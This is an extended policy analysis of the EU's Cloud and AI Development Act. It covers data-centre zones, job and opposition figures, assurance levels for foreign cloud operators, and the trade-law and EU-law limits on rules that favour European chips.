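The headline figure for the North East was 5,000 jobs. EuropeanPowell, drawing on *Zoned Out*, traces it to the developer and breaks it down into 1,600 direct jobs, 1,200 of them in construction, and 3,400 indirect jobs. The government told Parliament that it had made no specific assumptions about what kind of jobs the indirect ones would be or where. Officials also acknowledged using the 5,000 figure for South Wales as well and scaling it down to get 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire. The government commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales.

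*More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities*, from the science and technology department (DSIT), counts about 800 of the Lanarkshire jobs as non-construction. Scaling Blyth's 400 in the same proportion would give only about 270. The 800 figure may be reasonable, since it includes AI researchers and coders whom the department hopes the zone will attract, but those people don't need to live near the servers. The expert interviewed in UKTN's *AI growth zones are not the answer, warns data centre expert* (2025) similarly doubted that large training sites in remote regions would do much for the economy.

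Construction jobs are temporary, but a campus built in phases can provide them for a decade. Tax revenue may be worth more to the area than construction or permanent jobs. A council that keeps the full increase in business rates for 25 years gets a steady income that doesn't depend on how many people work in the building.

### Opposition in the United States

Data Center Watch's summary *Q1 2026* reports that American opponents "blocked or delayed" at least 75 data-centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Many news outlets have repeated this claim. Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks local campaigns, sells the project-by-project data separately, so outsiders can't easily check which projects it counted or why they stalled.

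The $130 billion total combines blocked projects, which may never be built, with delayed ones, which may open six months late. The first-quarter summary doesn't separate them, but Data Center Watch's first report, which covered two years, listed $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the proportions were similar in early 2026, about $37 billion of the $130 billion was blocked. Fortune's wording, "delayed or cancelled", makes the blocked part sound more final than the original does. Delays are also hard to attribute to protest alone, because the same projects may be short of power or tenants.

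The upward trend is more convincing than the total. Data Center Watch counted $156 billion of blocked and delayed projects in all of 2025 (The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026)), and the first quarter of 2026 alone reached more than four-fifths of that. Active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, in 49 states. Some of that increase could come from better counting, but legislation is easier to verify. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first.

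Residents usually complain about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space, none of which a faster permit addresses. If an acceleration zone shortens the official procedure by removing the stage at which people raise these complaints, lawsuits and opposition at elections may cancel out some of the time saved.

### Bargaining before the permit

Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that existing data centres brought towns short-term construction work but few lasting benefits, and that the current rush to build gives communities unusual negotiating power for a limited time. A town loses that power once it consents. If a zone's baseline permit is granted before developers arrive and contains no local terms, they have no reason to offer any.

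Lanarkshire's community fund shows what the terms might look like and where they can fail. The government announced up to £543 million over 15 years for training, charities and local projects, and an independent board with local members will decide how to spend it. But the money will be paid as data-centre capacity comes online. If payments were proportional to capacity, 500 megawatts would bring in about £36 million a year and 25 megawatts £1.8 million. The town would have years of construction traffic before it received much of the money, and would get little if the project stalled. A contract could fix this by making part of the payment due when the developer receives its permit or reserves grid capacity.

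The cost looks affordable. For a 100-megawatt site, the full Lanarkshire rate would be about £7 million a year, roughly 5% of the operating surplus in the earlier hypothetical example. A developer that expects to gain €15 million for each month it opens sooner could pay that and still benefit from opening only slightly earlier.

Spotlight on Corruption calls for a moratorium on new data centres until the UK government sets strict, binding standards. That would protect towns from bad projects but also stop the ones that residents want. The UK's supply of computing power would then depend on how quickly ministers wrote the rules.

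The industry accepts the principle of local consent but says little about enforcing it. EUDCA (2026) welcomed CADA's zones and agreed that permitting must respect local communities while allowing infrastructure to be built in time. It also asked for clearer timelines for each permitting phase. Fixed local charges, published in advance, would fit that request better than a separate negotiation in every town.

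Some in the industry doubt the value of zones. *AI Growth Zones must strengthen, not fragment, the UK's digital infrastructure* (Data Centre Review, 2026) argues that fixing planning, power lines and costs for the whole sector would do far more than "isolated areas of preferential treatment". Spain's experience with renewables gives this some support. Sector-wide reform would also spread data centres more widely, along with their noise and local tax income.

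## Who controls the computing power once it is built?

The company that operates the servers controls them day to day, because it decides which customers can use them. The government where the data centre is located can limit what the operator does, as can the chip supplier and any government whose laws can compel either company. An acceleration zone relies mainly on control over territory. CADA deals with operators separately, through the four Union assurance levels, which apply to cloud services sold to public bodies and do not cover the origin of hardware.

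### Four layers of control

| Layer | What a foreign company or government could do | How soon it would hurt | EU rules that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Little directly, if the site is in the EU | – | National planning, energy and security law, CADA's zone rules |
| Owner and operator | Suspend customers or give their capacity to others | Minutes | Assurance levels for public customers, the Data Act's rules on switching |
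| Chip supplier | Withhold new chips, spare parts or software updates | Months to years | Chips Act 2.0, but weakly |
| Legal system | Order a company to hand over data or stop serving someone | Days to weeks | The GDPR, the Data Act and assurance levels 2 to 4 |

The country where a data centre stands can inspect it, restrict its electricity or, in an extreme case, take it over. Taking control can provoke retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law to control major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months. A government that seized a hyperscaler's data centre would also have only limited control over its operation, because the software that assigns work to the machines and the engineers who maintain it are mostly part of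 the company's worldwide organisation.

An operator can do harm much faster. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* describes the abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model nine days after the Commission published CADA, and treats it as proof of the dependence that European policymakers had warned about. A company that loses one model can often switch to another in days, but a hospital that keeps all its records and programs with one cloud company can't move that quickly. The EU's Data Act of 2023 requires cloud companies to let customers switch, but that mostly helps customers who have already arranged an alternative.

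Foreign law can compel an operator to act against its wishes. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, companies subject to US law may have to disclose data they control, wherever they store it. A University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry, cited in the German article *Cloud*, concluded that this includes data in EU data centres. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a foreign court order is generally not grounds for handing over personal data unless an international agreement supports it. A cloud company with an American parent could therefore receive an order that forces it to break either EU or American law.

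Sanctions are another route to control. According to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*, van Lanschot asked whether a ministry, a hospital or a grid operator would be next, after a court had already been affected. He was probably referring to the International Criminal Court, whose chief prosecutor reportedly lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court.

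Chip suppliers also have power over data centres, but it takes effect more slowly. In January 2025 the United States published the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to many countries, including several EU members. The US government withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. If the rule had stayed, data centres in those countries would have kept running on the chips they had. If 5% of the 40,000 accelerators at the hypothetical 100-megawatt site failed each year and the operator couldn't replace them, the site would still have about 34,000 after three years, but competitors elsewhere would have newer chips by then.

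### One company could fill a zone

In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Articles 10 to 13 set no conditions on who owns or operates a data centre. An American hyperscaler could take every plot in a zone and get the faster permits for each. *Cloud* reports that the news site netzpolitik.org interprets the text the same way.

Article 11's ban on foreclosure comes closest to a limit. Suppose a zone has room for 300 megawatts and an American cloud company applies for all of it, with finance and customers ready. The company isn't speculating, because it intends to build. A smaller European rival could complain of foreclosure, but would have to show that losing this zone impedes competition, which is hard if another zone has space. Article 12 also directs information points to pay particular attention to small and medium-sized companies, but this only helps them get advice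 and doesn't give them land.

Parliament's negotiators don't seem inclined to add an ownership test. Matheson reports that they want to attract investment that strengthens the EU's technological capacity, without discouraging foreign investors. There is a reasonable case for that. A retailer that wants a quick chatbot may care little who owns the servers, and a foreign-owned site in Spain is at least subject to Spanish inspectors and courts, unlike a site in Virginia.

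### What each assurance level demands

Title IV of CADA addresses foreign operators, and Annex II of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) defines the four assurance levels. At every level, the provider must be established in the EU and keep its servers there. Customers' data must generally stay there too.

| Level | Can a foreign-controlled company qualify? | Staff and support | Software from outside the EU |
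|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, unless its home country makes companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them | Support may come from outside the EU | Allowed |
| 2 | Yes, if it proves that its owner and its owner's government can't read the data or disrupt the service | In the EU | Allowed, with remote-control features blocked, security-relevant code audited and a plan for replacing it |
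| 3 | No, unless the Commission has approved its home country | EU citizens | As at level 2 |
| 4 | No | EU citizens | Allowed only if no foreign company or government effectively controls it |

The level 1 condition on software flaws probably excludes Chinese-owned companies, because China has had a rule on reporting such flaws since 2021. American companies should meet the condition.

Level 2 is the hardest to judge. The provider must show that it has "prevented" foreign access, although its parent company remains subject to foreign orders. The provider could let customers hold the encryption keys, so it has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for stored files, but an AI model has to process readable data. Some chips can keep data encrypted except inside a protected area that the operator can't see into, but the customer then has to trust the chip's designer, which is often American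 too.

For level 1, a provider assesses itself and a national authority confirms the result, though small companies' statements are accepted automatically. Levels 2 to 4 require a yearly independent audit, which the provider pays for. Auditors trace shareholders up to the ultimate owners, look for vetoes and board seats, and consider whether commercial or financial links give an outsider influence over strategic decisions. They might therefore examine a loan from a chip supplier to a European cloud company that used the money to buy the supplier's accelerators.

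The authority in the country of a provider's main establishment recognises the provider, and other countries then have 60 days to object. William Fry's *Cloud Computing, AI and EU Cloud Control* calls Ireland the EU home of all three American hyperscalers, so one small country's officials could assess much of the market. Matheson reports that Solier and van Lanschot fear "label shopping", where providers seek the most lenient authority, and that they want common EU standards and accredited auditors.

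An approved home country could open level 3 to foreign-controlled companies. Article 18 sets six conditions, including that the country can't force cloud companies to apply its sanctions unless EU or national law also accepts them. Taken literally, any country with sanctions of its own could fail that. The United States would also struggle with the conditions on data access and on withholding technology. (Annex II refers to these approvals as coming under Article 19, evidently a numbering mistake.)

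### The chips the levels leave out

Annex II expressly excludes hardware. Auditors would check delivery notes and asset registers to confirm that the servers are in the EU, but would not check who designed or made the chips inside them. Two accounts go further than the annex. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* reports that the most critical tier "would effectively require EU-made hardware and software", and William Fry describes level 4 as ruling out foreign interference "at any layer".

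The software condition at level 4 may nonetheless keep most American accelerators out. Accelerators need drivers and libraries, which the condition covers because they are software. Nvidia decides how to develop its drivers and libraries and when to fix their faults, which is close to the annex's definition of effective control. On a strict reading, a level 4 service could own Nvidia chips but not run them with Nvidia's software.

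A provider might avoid the test of effective control by using open-source software, for which Annex II has a separate condition that only requires the provider to block remote tampering. It is unclear whether that condition replaces the test or adds to it. If auditors took the strict view, European designers such as Axelera and VSORA, which write their own software, would gain an advantage in this small market. The place of manufacture wouldn't matter, so a French-designed accelerator made in Taiwan would pass.

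At levels 2 and 3, the provider can use a foreign company's software if auditors can examine the source code of its security-relevant parts. Nvidia may agree to that for its biggest customers. A small European cloud company would have less influence over Nvidia, so the rule could be hardest on the providers it is meant to help.

### How much public computing this would cover

Public bodies would have to assess their activities within a year of CADA's entry into force. Ordinary activities would need level 1, and those that contribute to public order in areas such as justice, defence or health would need level 2, 3 or 4. A body whose provider didn't meet the required level would have up to 12 months to switch. Exceptions would apply if nothing suitable existed or the cost was disproportionate.

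*Cloud* reports that the Commission expects 70% of government data to be at level 1, 20% at level 2 and 9% at level 3, which leaves 1% for level 4. Foreign-controlled companies can qualify for levels 1 and 2, so American hyperscalers could still compete for about 90% of government data if they passed the level 2 audits.

Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, that the framework is "likely to preserve the status quo". One of their criticisms is that the Commission presents dependence as a question of sovereignty but treats it as an information-security risk. A buyer can choose a well-secured American service that poses a low security risk, yet the revenue still goes to the United States and decisions about future products are still made there.

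Public buyers can go further than the minimum. The Commission wrote eight sovereignty criteria for its own cloud contracts and in April 2026 chose four consortia made up mostly of European providers, according to *Cloud*. It did this before CADA existed, which suggests that a determined buyer doesn't need the law to do the same, though a small town may not have the staff to run such a tender.

Parliament's negotiators want wider coverage. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that private companies in critical sectors would have to check whether particular activities need level 2, 3 or 4. A power company might need a higher level for controlling its network but not for its payroll. Parliament's draft would also set a list of uses for each level, with health, tax and social security records at level 3 and defence at level 4, and reduce the transition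 period to six months. The Council's draft excludes defence and national security, which would remove much of what level 4 is for.

techUK represents British technology companies, which could lose contracts at levels 3 and 4, and it warns that demand for EU-based services would outrun supply. The Commission's complaint that European providers are too small makes that plausible. For AI services the problem would be worse, because a provider may need thousands of accelerators before it can take on its first hospital.

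### What the ownership figures measure

No published figure shows how much AI compute in the EU European companies control. The available numbers measure different things.

The most cited figure for the EU's share of AI computing is based on where machines are located, so it includes an American company's machines in Finland. *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) reports that the EU had 4.8% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, against 74.4% for the United States and 14.1% for China. The underlying study, by researchers at Epoch AI and RAND, captured only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputers and covered government machines more fully than private ones. If the EU relies more on public supercomputers than the United States does, 4.8% is too high. But the study also leaves out smaller clusters that run finished models, and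 the EU may have a larger share of those.

European providers' share of the cloud market is 13% in a study for the European Parliament that *Cloud* cites, close to the Commission's 15%. Both figures measure revenue from all cloud services, including storage and office software. European providers' share of AI compute could be lower, since the hyperscalers buy accelerators on a scale they can't match, or higher if specialised European GPU clouds have grown quickly.

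The best evidence on who owns the buildings is McKinsey's finding that American technology companies own most European data centres. The finding covers data centres in general, and an owner may be a landlord with no access to the tenant's machines.

The figures for chips are clearer. American companies supplied 96% of the AI chips sold in the EU in 2024, so nearly all AI compute there almost certainly depends on American chip designers, whoever operates it.

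CADA might improve the data on who owns computing capacity. The Commission's financial statement lists the share of installed EU data-centre capacity that European providers own as an indicator to track, but gives no starting value. Article 15 would legally require the Commission to monitor capacity and demand, but not ownership. Measuring capacity in megawatts would also count ordinary servers together with accelerators. A useful survey would record the owner, the operator and the number and model of accelerators at each large site.

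### Other conditions a zone could carry

Governments could require zones to meet conditions unrelated to chip origin, such as security standards. CFG proposed three tiers of security for its special compute zones. The basic tier would cover most commercial work, the middle one the training of large models, and the top one defence, elections and core public services. Every zone would offer the basic tier, and larger countries would also have to offer the others. Because these tiers would apply to a site, rather than to a service as CADA's assurance levels do, they would protect private customers too.

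The tiers draw on RAND's scale for protecting AI models from theft, where higher levels defend against more capable attackers. Shamir and Negele recommend level 3 and above for strategic sites, to guard against sophisticated states. In CFG's mapping, level 3 is the top of the tier that resists criminal groups and insiders, while defences against states range from level 3 to level 4. A minimum of level 3 would therefore be a weak guarantee against a hostile intelligence service. Better security also doesn't change who runs a site, so an American operator can still suspend a customer.

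Reserving capacity for public use would do more to determine who controls the computing power. CFG suggests that the most critical AI uses should run only in designated public data centres, and that an EU list should keep that category small. It warns that blanket sovereignty requirements would slow down Europe's AI companies. CADA's own version is voluntary. Public bodies could share spare computing with each other through the planned EuroCloud Federation, though Article 35 does require the body that shares to own the hardware.

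A zone could instead require private operators to reserve some of their machines for universities or hospitals. At the 100-megawatt site, giving away 10% of the computing would cost the operator about €8.2 million a month in lost income, more than half its surplus. Filling a fifth of the site with half-speed European accelerators would cost the operator the same amount, but reserving machines would let researchers use the computing it gave up. Charging researchers half price would halve the loss.

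CFG also wants operators to publish their water use, plans for reusing heat and hourly carbon emissions. A duty to report large training runs would take a similar form. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission when its training passes 10²⁵ operations. If each of the site's 40,000 accelerators did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, one customer using all of them would reach that total in about three days. The operator would almost certainly notice such a run, so its report would be a good check on the developer's.

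A developer could avoid a reporting duty confined to zones by splitting a training run between sites or using a data centre outside any zone. The duty would therefore mostly apply to companies with no reason to avoid it. Reporting and basic security requirements would both work better if they covered every large data centre.

### Becoming indispensable

Shamir and Negele doubt that the EU can become independent at every layer, because it would still rely on foreign chipmakers. They recommend "strategic indispensability", which means owning or hosting things that other countries need, including large data centres in Europe, and using them to bargain for chips and advanced AI models. They suggest aiming for 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030 and creating special zones in places with plentiful energy, such as France and the Nordic countries. In these zones, one authority would approve qualifying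 projects within, for example, 120 days.

The target is much more ambitious than the Commission's. If the world's AI compute grew tenfold by 2030, the EU's would have to grow about 31-fold to rise from 4.8% to 15%. Merely tripling its performance would reduce its share to about 1.4%. (Tripling megawatts would do better than that, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity.)

The submission doesn't test whether indispensability would work. Shamir and Negele list the change of strategy among their assumptions and did no original research for it. The main doubt is whether hosting someone else's data centre gives a government much bargaining power. Economists who study mining describe an "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign company has more bargaining power until it builds the mine and the host government has more afterwards, because the company can't move the mine. This fits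 an AI data centre poorly, because equipment makes up 80% of the investment at the hypothetical site and lasts only five years. An operator that disliked its treatment could put the next generation of chips somewhere else.

CFG also wants the EU to gain leverage by investing in remote attestation, which verifies a chip's location and that nobody has tampered with it. The United States could then sell to Europe with less fear that smugglers would send the chips on to China. But the verification would rely on cryptographic keys and software that the chip's designer probably controls. Europe would be accepting closer foreign monitoring of machines on its territory in return for more reliable access to chips, so the EU would need to settle who holds the keys before it agreed.

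ASML is indispensable because no other company makes extreme-ultraviolet machines. But even its bargaining position can depend on foreign suppliers, since the machines' light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. The Dutch government also restricted exports to China partly under American pressure.

A zone's electricity supply may give a government more influence over operators than the buildings do. Developers in many countries are short of grid connections, and an operator can't move one abroad. If a zone had several hundred megawatts ready to use, the government could ask for a lot in return, such as computing capacity reserved for public use or guaranteed service during a dispute. It would keep that influence only if the connection returned to the zone when the operator left or broke the agreement.

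## Would a chip-origin condition survive trade law and EU law?

The chip criterion in Article 14 of CADA would probably breach a World Trade Organization (WTO) rule on equal treatment, but it is so weak that a foreign government might never challenge it. A discount on network charges for European chips, or a quota of them in every zone, would almost certainly fail a legal challenge. EU law restrains national governments more than the EU itself, so a country that wrote its own chip rule for its zones would be in the weakest legal position. The threat of American retaliation may matter more than any of these legal limits.

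### Four rules against favouring domestic goods

The WTO's members include the EU, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. One of its agreements, the GATT, lets members charge tariffs at the border within agreed limits. Once an imported product has entered, Article III:4 requires the member to treat it no less favourably than like domestic products in any rule that affects its sale, purchase or use. This applies to voluntary incentives as well as obligations. In 1958 a GATT panel found against Italy for offering farmers cheap loans to buy Italian-made machinery. A complainant doesn't have to prove lost sales, because the rule protects the chance to compete on equal terms.

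A second agreement, on trade-related investment measures (TRIMs), applies the same principle to conditions on investors. It bans rules that require a company to buy or use domestic products, even when compliance is only "necessary to obtain an advantage".

Article 3.1(b) of the Subsidies Agreement bans subsidies that depend on using domestic instead of imported goods, even if that is only one of several conditions. The complainant does not have to show harm, and a member that loses must withdraw the subsidy without delay. The ban applies only if there is a subsidy, meaning a financial contribution from a government, or from a private body acting on its instructions, that leaves the recipient better off than the market would.

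The Agreement on Government Procurement binds only its signatories. On the contracts it covers, their public buyers must treat each other's suppliers equally and may not consider "offsets", such as a promise to use local content. The agreement doesn't apply to a private developer's purchases, but it matters for Article 32 of CADA, under which public buyers would give points for European hardware. Although those points would carry little weight, the ban on offsets has no exception for small preferences. Chips Act 2.0 largely avoids this problem by counting companies from signatory countries as domestic, but CADA has no such rule for its hardware points.

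### How Ontario and India lost

Japan and the EU challenged the local-content rule in Ontario's feed-in tariff, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on it in May 2013. Canada mainly argued that the government was buying electricity for public purposes, and that the GATT exempts such purchases from equal treatment. The Appellate Body rejected this defence because the government bought electricity, while the rule discriminated against foreign turbines and solar panels. The rule therefore breached both the GATT and the TRIMs Agreement.

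The same reasoning would defeat a similar defence of a European chip rule. A health ministry that rents computing power buys a service. If it required the data centre to install European accelerators, the rule would discriminate against non-European chips, which the ministry does not buy.

Ontario did avoid a finding that its scheme broke the subsidy ban. The judges could not agree on whether the guaranteed price was a subsidy, since nobody could say what a market price for wind and solar power would have been. The panel saw no proof of a benefit. The Appellate Body overturned the panel's reasoning but lacked the facts to decide the question.

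In 2016, India lost a case that the United States had brought over India's restricted solar auctions. India repeated the procurement defence, which failed for the same reason, and added that solar cells were in short supply because Indian factories made too few. The GATT allows some measures to deal with shortages, but the Appellate Body held that supply includes imports, and foreign companies were offering plenty of cells. Europe makes hardly any accelerators, but by the same reasoning that would not count as a shortage as long as American designers will sell to it.

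Both schemes required anyone who wanted the contract to use local equipment. In 2019 a panel also ruled against a milder approach, in which several American states paid extra for renewable equipment made in the state but let developers claim the ordinary support with equipment from anywhere. The United States appealed, and the appeal is still undecided.

### Three designs for a European rule

| Rule | Article 14 as written | Grid or fee discount for European chips | Chip quota for zones |
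|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment (GATT and TRIMs) | Probably a breach | Breach | Clear breach |
| Ban on domestic-content subsidies | Arguable, and only once money follows the label | Fee discount probably a breach, queue priority probably not a subsidy | Applies only if the zone also offers money or cheap land |
| Procurement agreement | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

Article 14 has two defences. First, the label brings no benefit of its own, since all the money mentioned in the recitals depends on later decisions, so a complainant might wait for the first grant. Second, developers can get the label without European chips by meeting two of the other four criteria.

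A 2000 case about Canadian car factories shows the limits of the second defence. Canada exempted some carmakers from import duties if they added enough value in Canada, which they could do through wages as well as Canadian parts. The panel still found a breach of equal treatment, because Canadian parts helped a company qualify and imported parts didn't. On the subsidy ban, the Appellate Body held that the outcome depended on whether carmakers could realistically qualify without Canadian parts, but it didn't have enough evidence to decide.

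By that test the EU has a decent argument on subsidies, since most ways of earning the label don't involve chips. A complainant would answer with a 2002 ruling against an American tax break for exporters. The United States argued that companies could also earn the tax break on goods made abroad, but the Appellate Body replied that a second route did not make the first one lawful. Similarly, a data centre that serves hospitals and meets no other criterion could get the label and a grant if it used European chips but not if it used American ones, so its subsidy would depend on the chips.

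The network-charge discount is easier to attack because eligibility depends directly on where the chips come from. If a government paid for the discount, or told grid operators to grant it, it would probably count as a subsidy. A better place in the connection queue costs the grid operator no money, so the subsidy ban may not cover it, but the equal-treatment rules would because it is plainly an advantage. EU energy law would also make either measure hard to introduce. China's reported electricity discounts for data centres with domestic chips look vulnerable on the same grounds, but the EU would find it awkward to complain about them if it ran a similar scheme.

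A domestic-content quota is a classic example of a trade law violation. Article III:5 of the GATT separately bans rules that require a set proportion of a product to come from domestic sources.

### Does "designed and/or manufactured" help?

Trade law generally treats a chip as originating where it was made. VSORA's Jotunn8 accelerator, designed in France and manufactured in Taiwan, is therefore an import, yet it meets the Article 14 criterion. A developer could satisfy the criterion entirely with imports, which makes it somewhat harder to argue that a grant depends on using domestic instead of imported goods.

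The wording gives less protection against an equal-treatment challenge. Judges compare how a rule treats imports as a group with how it treats domestic products as a group. Under Article 14, every chip made in the EU qualifies, but an imported chip qualifies only if it was designed in the EU. The rule would still treat Nvidia's accelerators worse than a processor from Intel's Irish factory, for a reason unrelated to what either chip does.

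A criterion based on design alone would be safer, because it would exclude a chip made in the EU for a foreign designer and accept one made in Taiwan for a European designer. It would still carry some risk, because the TRIMs Agreement also covers products "from any domestic source", which might include a Taiwanese-made chip that the developer has to buy from a French company.

The Commission's own explanations would not help the EU in such a dispute. Its memorandum on Chips Act 2.0 describes local demand as a way to strengthen local chip supply, and lists CADA among the measures that will create that demand. This is sensible industrial policy, but the GATT has no exception for such policies.

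### Public order and national security

The European Commission prepares a public-order defence in recital 64 of CADA, which cites the clause in the procurement agreement that allows measures necessary to protect "public morals, order or safety". The clause could justify the assurance levels for cloud services, since a foreign government that can read a ministry's files or switch off its systems threatens public order fairly directly.

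The public-order exception is a poor fit for chips. It applies to government purchases, and the GATT's general exceptions mention public morals but not public order. Even for Article 32, the EU would have to show that points for European hardware are necessary. It would be hard to present them as essential protection, because the EU's own assurance levels leave hardware out and Article 32 says the points must be "not decisive".

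The national-security exception is broader. GATT Article XXI lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, for example in war or another emergency in international relations. The United States reads this as leaving the decision to each government, but WTO panels have disagreed. In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, the panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and found that one did because the two countries were close to war. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency of that kind.

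For chips, the EU could point to the supply shortages and attempts at economic coercion that the European Commission lists in the Chips Act 2.0 memorandum, such as the Nexperia case. A blockade of Taiwan would almost certainly qualify as an emergency. General dependence on American designers probably wouldn't, and many of the suppliers that a European preference would disadvantage are in friendly countries. The package came two days after the EU signalled that it would align with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to coordinate chip export controls against China (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*). It would be odd for the EU to plead an emergency against the other members of that initiative.

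If the EU invoked the security exception, Washington would find it awkward to object, because it imposed its own chip tariff in January on national-security grounds. But the EU would undermine its long-held position that governments should not be the sole judges of their own security claims. It is also unsettled whether the exception can excuse a breach of the Subsidies Agreement, which has no security clause of its own.

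### What losing would cost

A WTO ruling would not strike down Article 14. The EU's Court of Justice generally refuses to test EU laws against WTO agreements, so a chip company could not get the law annulled for breaching them. Only governments can bring WTO cases. The loser gets time to comply and pays nothing for past harm. If it doesn't comply, the winner can impose tariffs in proportion to the trade it is losing. That loss would be close to zero for a criterion that developers can meet with power chips they would have bought anyway.

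Appeals have also broken down because the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. The EU has agreed a substitute appeal procedure with a group of members that includes China and Japan but not the United States. A Chinese complaint could therefore end in a ruling that binds the EU, whereas a US complaint might not. The United States also has faster ways to respond.

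### State aid and the single market

EU State aid law treats the three designs differently. A faster permit is not State aid, because the government gives up no money. A grant to a strategic project usually is State aid, and so is a fee discount if the state pays for it. According to Recital 89, CADA does not change the ordinary State aid rules.

EU State aid rules make it harder to attach chip-origin conditions to grants. The General Block Exemption Regulation exempts many kinds of aid from advance approval, but not aid that depends on using domestic instead of imported goods. A government that added a chip-origin condition to an otherwise exempt grant would have to notify the Commission and wait for approval. Grants that the Commission pays directly from EU funds are not State aid, though the WTO would still count them as subsidies.

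The free movement of goods is a bigger obstacle for national governments. The EU treaties ban restrictions on trade between member countries unless a good public-interest reason justifies them. In 1990 the Court of Justice ruled against an Italian law that made public bodies buy at least 30% of their supplies from companies with plants in southern Italy, even though the law also disadvantaged companies in northern Italy. The court held that classifying the preference as State aid would not have made the law legal.

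A zone rule that favoured French chips over German ones would fail for the same reason. A rule that favoured any European chip looks safer, since it treats all member countries alike, but under the treaties, imported goods that have cleared customs can move between member countries as freely as European ones. If a distributor imported American accelerators through Rotterdam and sold them to a data centre near Marseille, a French zone rule that excluded them would restrict trade between the Netherlands and France.

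France's best precedent would be a 1984 case in which Ireland made petrol importers buy part of their supply from the country's only refinery. The court accepted that public security could justify this, because a modern country can't function without fuel, but the requirement had to be limited to the minimum the country needed in a crisis. A government could argue that computing power has become just as essential. But a country that stops receiving petrol runs out within weeks, whereas a data centre that stops receiving accelerators keeps running on the ones it has. A security case would be stronger for spare parts than for a fixed share of new purchases.

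The EU legislature could authorise a European preference that a country could not introduce alone, but Article 14 gives national governments no power to consider chip origin when they allocate land or permits.

### What the two legal bases allow

Every EU law needs a basis in the treaties, and CADA has two. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that the single market works better. Article 173(3) allows it to support the competitiveness of industry, but not by harmonising national laws. The European Commission explains in recitals 7 to 9 that the two serve separate objectives. Article 173(3) covers the research and innovation programmes in Title II, and Article 114 covers computing capacity and the rules for cloud services.

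That division puts the strategic-project label under Article 114, but the label harmonises no national rules. The Commission may award it to individual projects, which looks more like industrial support. The mismatch is unlikely to get the law annulled, because Parliament and the Council adopt laws under both articles by the same procedure, and the court tends to treat a wrong choice between such bases as a formality. The 2023 Chips Act uses the same two articles.

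A chip quota for zones would have more trouble. Article 173(3) could not support it, because a quota imposes a uniform rule on national permitting systems. The article also rules out measures that could distort competition, and a quota is meant to do that. This leaves Article 114. In 2000 the court annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because the same power, under its earlier number, did not allow the EU to regulate the market in general. A law based on Article 114 has to remove real obstacles to trade or prevent likely ones. In the memorandum, the Commission complains that countries differ in how they expand capacity, set sustainability requirements and issue permits, but it does not mention differences in national rules on chips.

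If several countries introduced conflicting chip rules, the EU would have a better reason to harmonise them. But if the law's real aim was to limit imports, opponents could argue that it belonged under Article 207, the EU's power over trade policy, which CADA doesn't cite.

### Forty billion dollars of American chips

In July 2025 the EU and the United States reached a trade deal at Turnberry, in Scotland. Under the joint statement that followed in August, the EU "intends" to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. This is a political undertaking that no court can enforce. The statement sets no deadline for the chips, and the EU can't make most of the purchases itself, because private companies equip most data centres.

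The amount is also less restrictive than it sounds. At the €80,000 per accelerator assumed for the hypothetical 100-megawatt site, and an exchange rate of about $1.16 to the euro, $40 billion would buy around 430,000 accelerators with their servers, enough for eleven such sites. The planned AI gigafactories would together need at least 220,000 chips, so they could take half of that or more. The Commission expects data-centre capacity in the EU to grow by about 16 gigawatts by 2030. If only a quarter of this were for AI, the equipment would cost about €130 billion, and the promised purchases would make up just over a quarter of that spending. This would leave room for a modest European quota, but Washington would be unlikely to see one as in the spirit of the deal.

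By the summer, other disputes had already strained the deal. In a July statement published by EIN Presswire as *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, the US Trade Representative objected to a fine of nearly $1 billion on Google, two other measures against the company and a state-backed loan to Airbus, and warned of "a real risk to the continuation of transatlantic stability". According to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, President Trump then announced an investigation, citing unfair fines on American technology companies. He used Section 301, a law that lets the United States impose tariffs over foreign practices it considers unfair, without waiting for a WTO ruling. The investigation was not about CADA, but it gives Washington a ready way to respond to a chip rule it dislikes.

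American objections to the June package itself have focused on cloud services. Two days after the Commission published it, Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, admitted he hadn't studied the details but said he was worried about Europe trying to "decouple" from the United States on technology, according to TAG24's *EU should side with Washington in "AI war" with China*. In *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, Heiber (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that Europe was shutting American companies out of sensitive cloud work.

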